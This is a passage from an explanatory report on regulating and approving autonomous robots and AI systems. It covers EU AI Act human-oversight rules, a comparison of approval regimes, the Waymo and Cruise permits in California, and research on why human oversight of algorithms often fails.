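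*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The article concerns supervision during use, so it doesn't require anyone to show before deployment that a nurse can predict what the robot will do.

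The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A surgical robot that counts as a medical device stays under the AI Act, although the Commission may limit requirements that duplicate other laws.

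The Omnibus also changed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The term covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks, and components whose failure endangers people or property. According to an explanatory passage, systems intended only for automation or convenience do not perform a safety function. A supplier could therefore argue that its policy only automates deliveries, while an injured patient's lawyer could reply that a faulty policy endangers people whatever its purpose. The second part of the definition supports the lawyer's argument, unless the supplier shows that a separate safety function removes the danger.

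The table compares these rules with two other approval systems. EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

| Rule | Who must be convinced | Main evidence | What happens after an update |
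|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | An independent assessor | A safety case | The developer reassesses the parts of the case that the change affects |
| ISO 10218:2025 | The manufacturer and the installer, and often a customer or certifier | A risk assessment and tests of safety functions | A relevant change calls for a new assessment |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The developer and the assessor of a safety function that uses AI | Risk analysis, verification and monitoring | IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, requires an analysis of the change |
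| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, and in some cases an outside body | Technical documents, a risk assessment and test results | An outside body that approved the design must approve changes that could affect compliance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, and in some cases an outside body | Technical documents, tests and oversight measures | A substantial change that the original assessment did not cover requires a new assessment |
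| EU rules for automated vehicles | A national approval authority | An audit, simulations, and track and road tests | The authority decides whether the change needs further tests or a new approval |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior defence officials, before development and again before use, unless the weapon is exempt | Realistic tests, including against adversaries | Changes, including those caused by machine learning, require further tests |

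As an example, the EU vehicle rules suggest an acceptance criterion of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating this with only test drives would take about 30 million hours without a death, so the authority has to rely heavily on simulations and on its audit of the manufacturer.

The AI Act gives suppliers a reason to postpone useful updates or describe them as minor. If a supplier has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

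A retrained policy can behave differently even if the robot and the network's structure stay the same, as the policies retrained by Zhao's group did in ordinary scenes. The exemption depends on whether a change in design is "significant", but the rule sets no threshold for changes in behaviour. A hospital could avoid this uncertainty by requiring in its contract a new acceptance test after any change to the network's weights.

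### How California and Waymo approved driverless cars

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Both companies already had permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Under the rules at the time, a manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. The city's fire department had objected because driverless cars had obstructed its crews, and such incidents may not appear in collision counts.

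In October, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but it is dangerous when a person is under the vehicle. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

Waymo has published more about how it decides a system is ready. Its 2020 paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, describes checks on the hardware, the driving behaviour and the company's operations. The evidence comes from hazard analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads, and senior staff review it before deployment. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 Waymo paper by Favarò and colleagues, sets out criteria for reviewing each new software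 release, so an update does reopen approval within the company.

Outsiders can examine this method for omitted risks and, after deployment, compare Waymo's reported collisions with those of human drivers. They can't reproduce the decision to approve a particular release, because the papers don't include all the test results and thresholds behind it. A passenger on the first day is therefore trusting Waymo's judgement and the regulator's decision to accept it.

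### Responsibility without the ability to check

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that assign people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can therefore make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift responsibility from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. A cleaner who signs a robot's acceptance form could likewise be blamed for a fault she had no realistic chance of finding.

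Green studied government decisions, not robots, but the experiments in which people misjudged many robot specifications support his concern. Organisations that approve robots rarely test their own reviewers' accuracy in this way. The same is true of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues cite several projects that show teams can follow the method, but these projects don't measure how often its reviewers reject an unsafe system.

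The Omnibus has also weakened a related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now help their staff develop knowledge of AI, but the European Union states that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The AI Act still requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose competent and trained overseers. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition.

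The Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. Article 14 refers particularly to risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, and it mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system. A stop button can also help someone who couldn't have judged the policy in advance. The nurse may not foresee that the robot will enter the surgical ward, but she can stop it at the door if she is there.

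*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) accepts that oversight often fails and argues that, to be effective, overseers need the power to change what happens, sufficient understanding of the situation, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. A cleaner who signs the acceptance form may have good intentions and control over her own actions, but she lacks sufficient understanding, and perhaps also the authority to reject the robot.

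Green proposes that an institution should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public can review the decision. For robots, a regulator could ask reviewers to assess a set of policies that includes some with known faults. This would be expensive, and reviewers might learn to recognise planted faults without getting better at finding real ones. But the regulator would know how many of the faulty policies its reviewers had approved.
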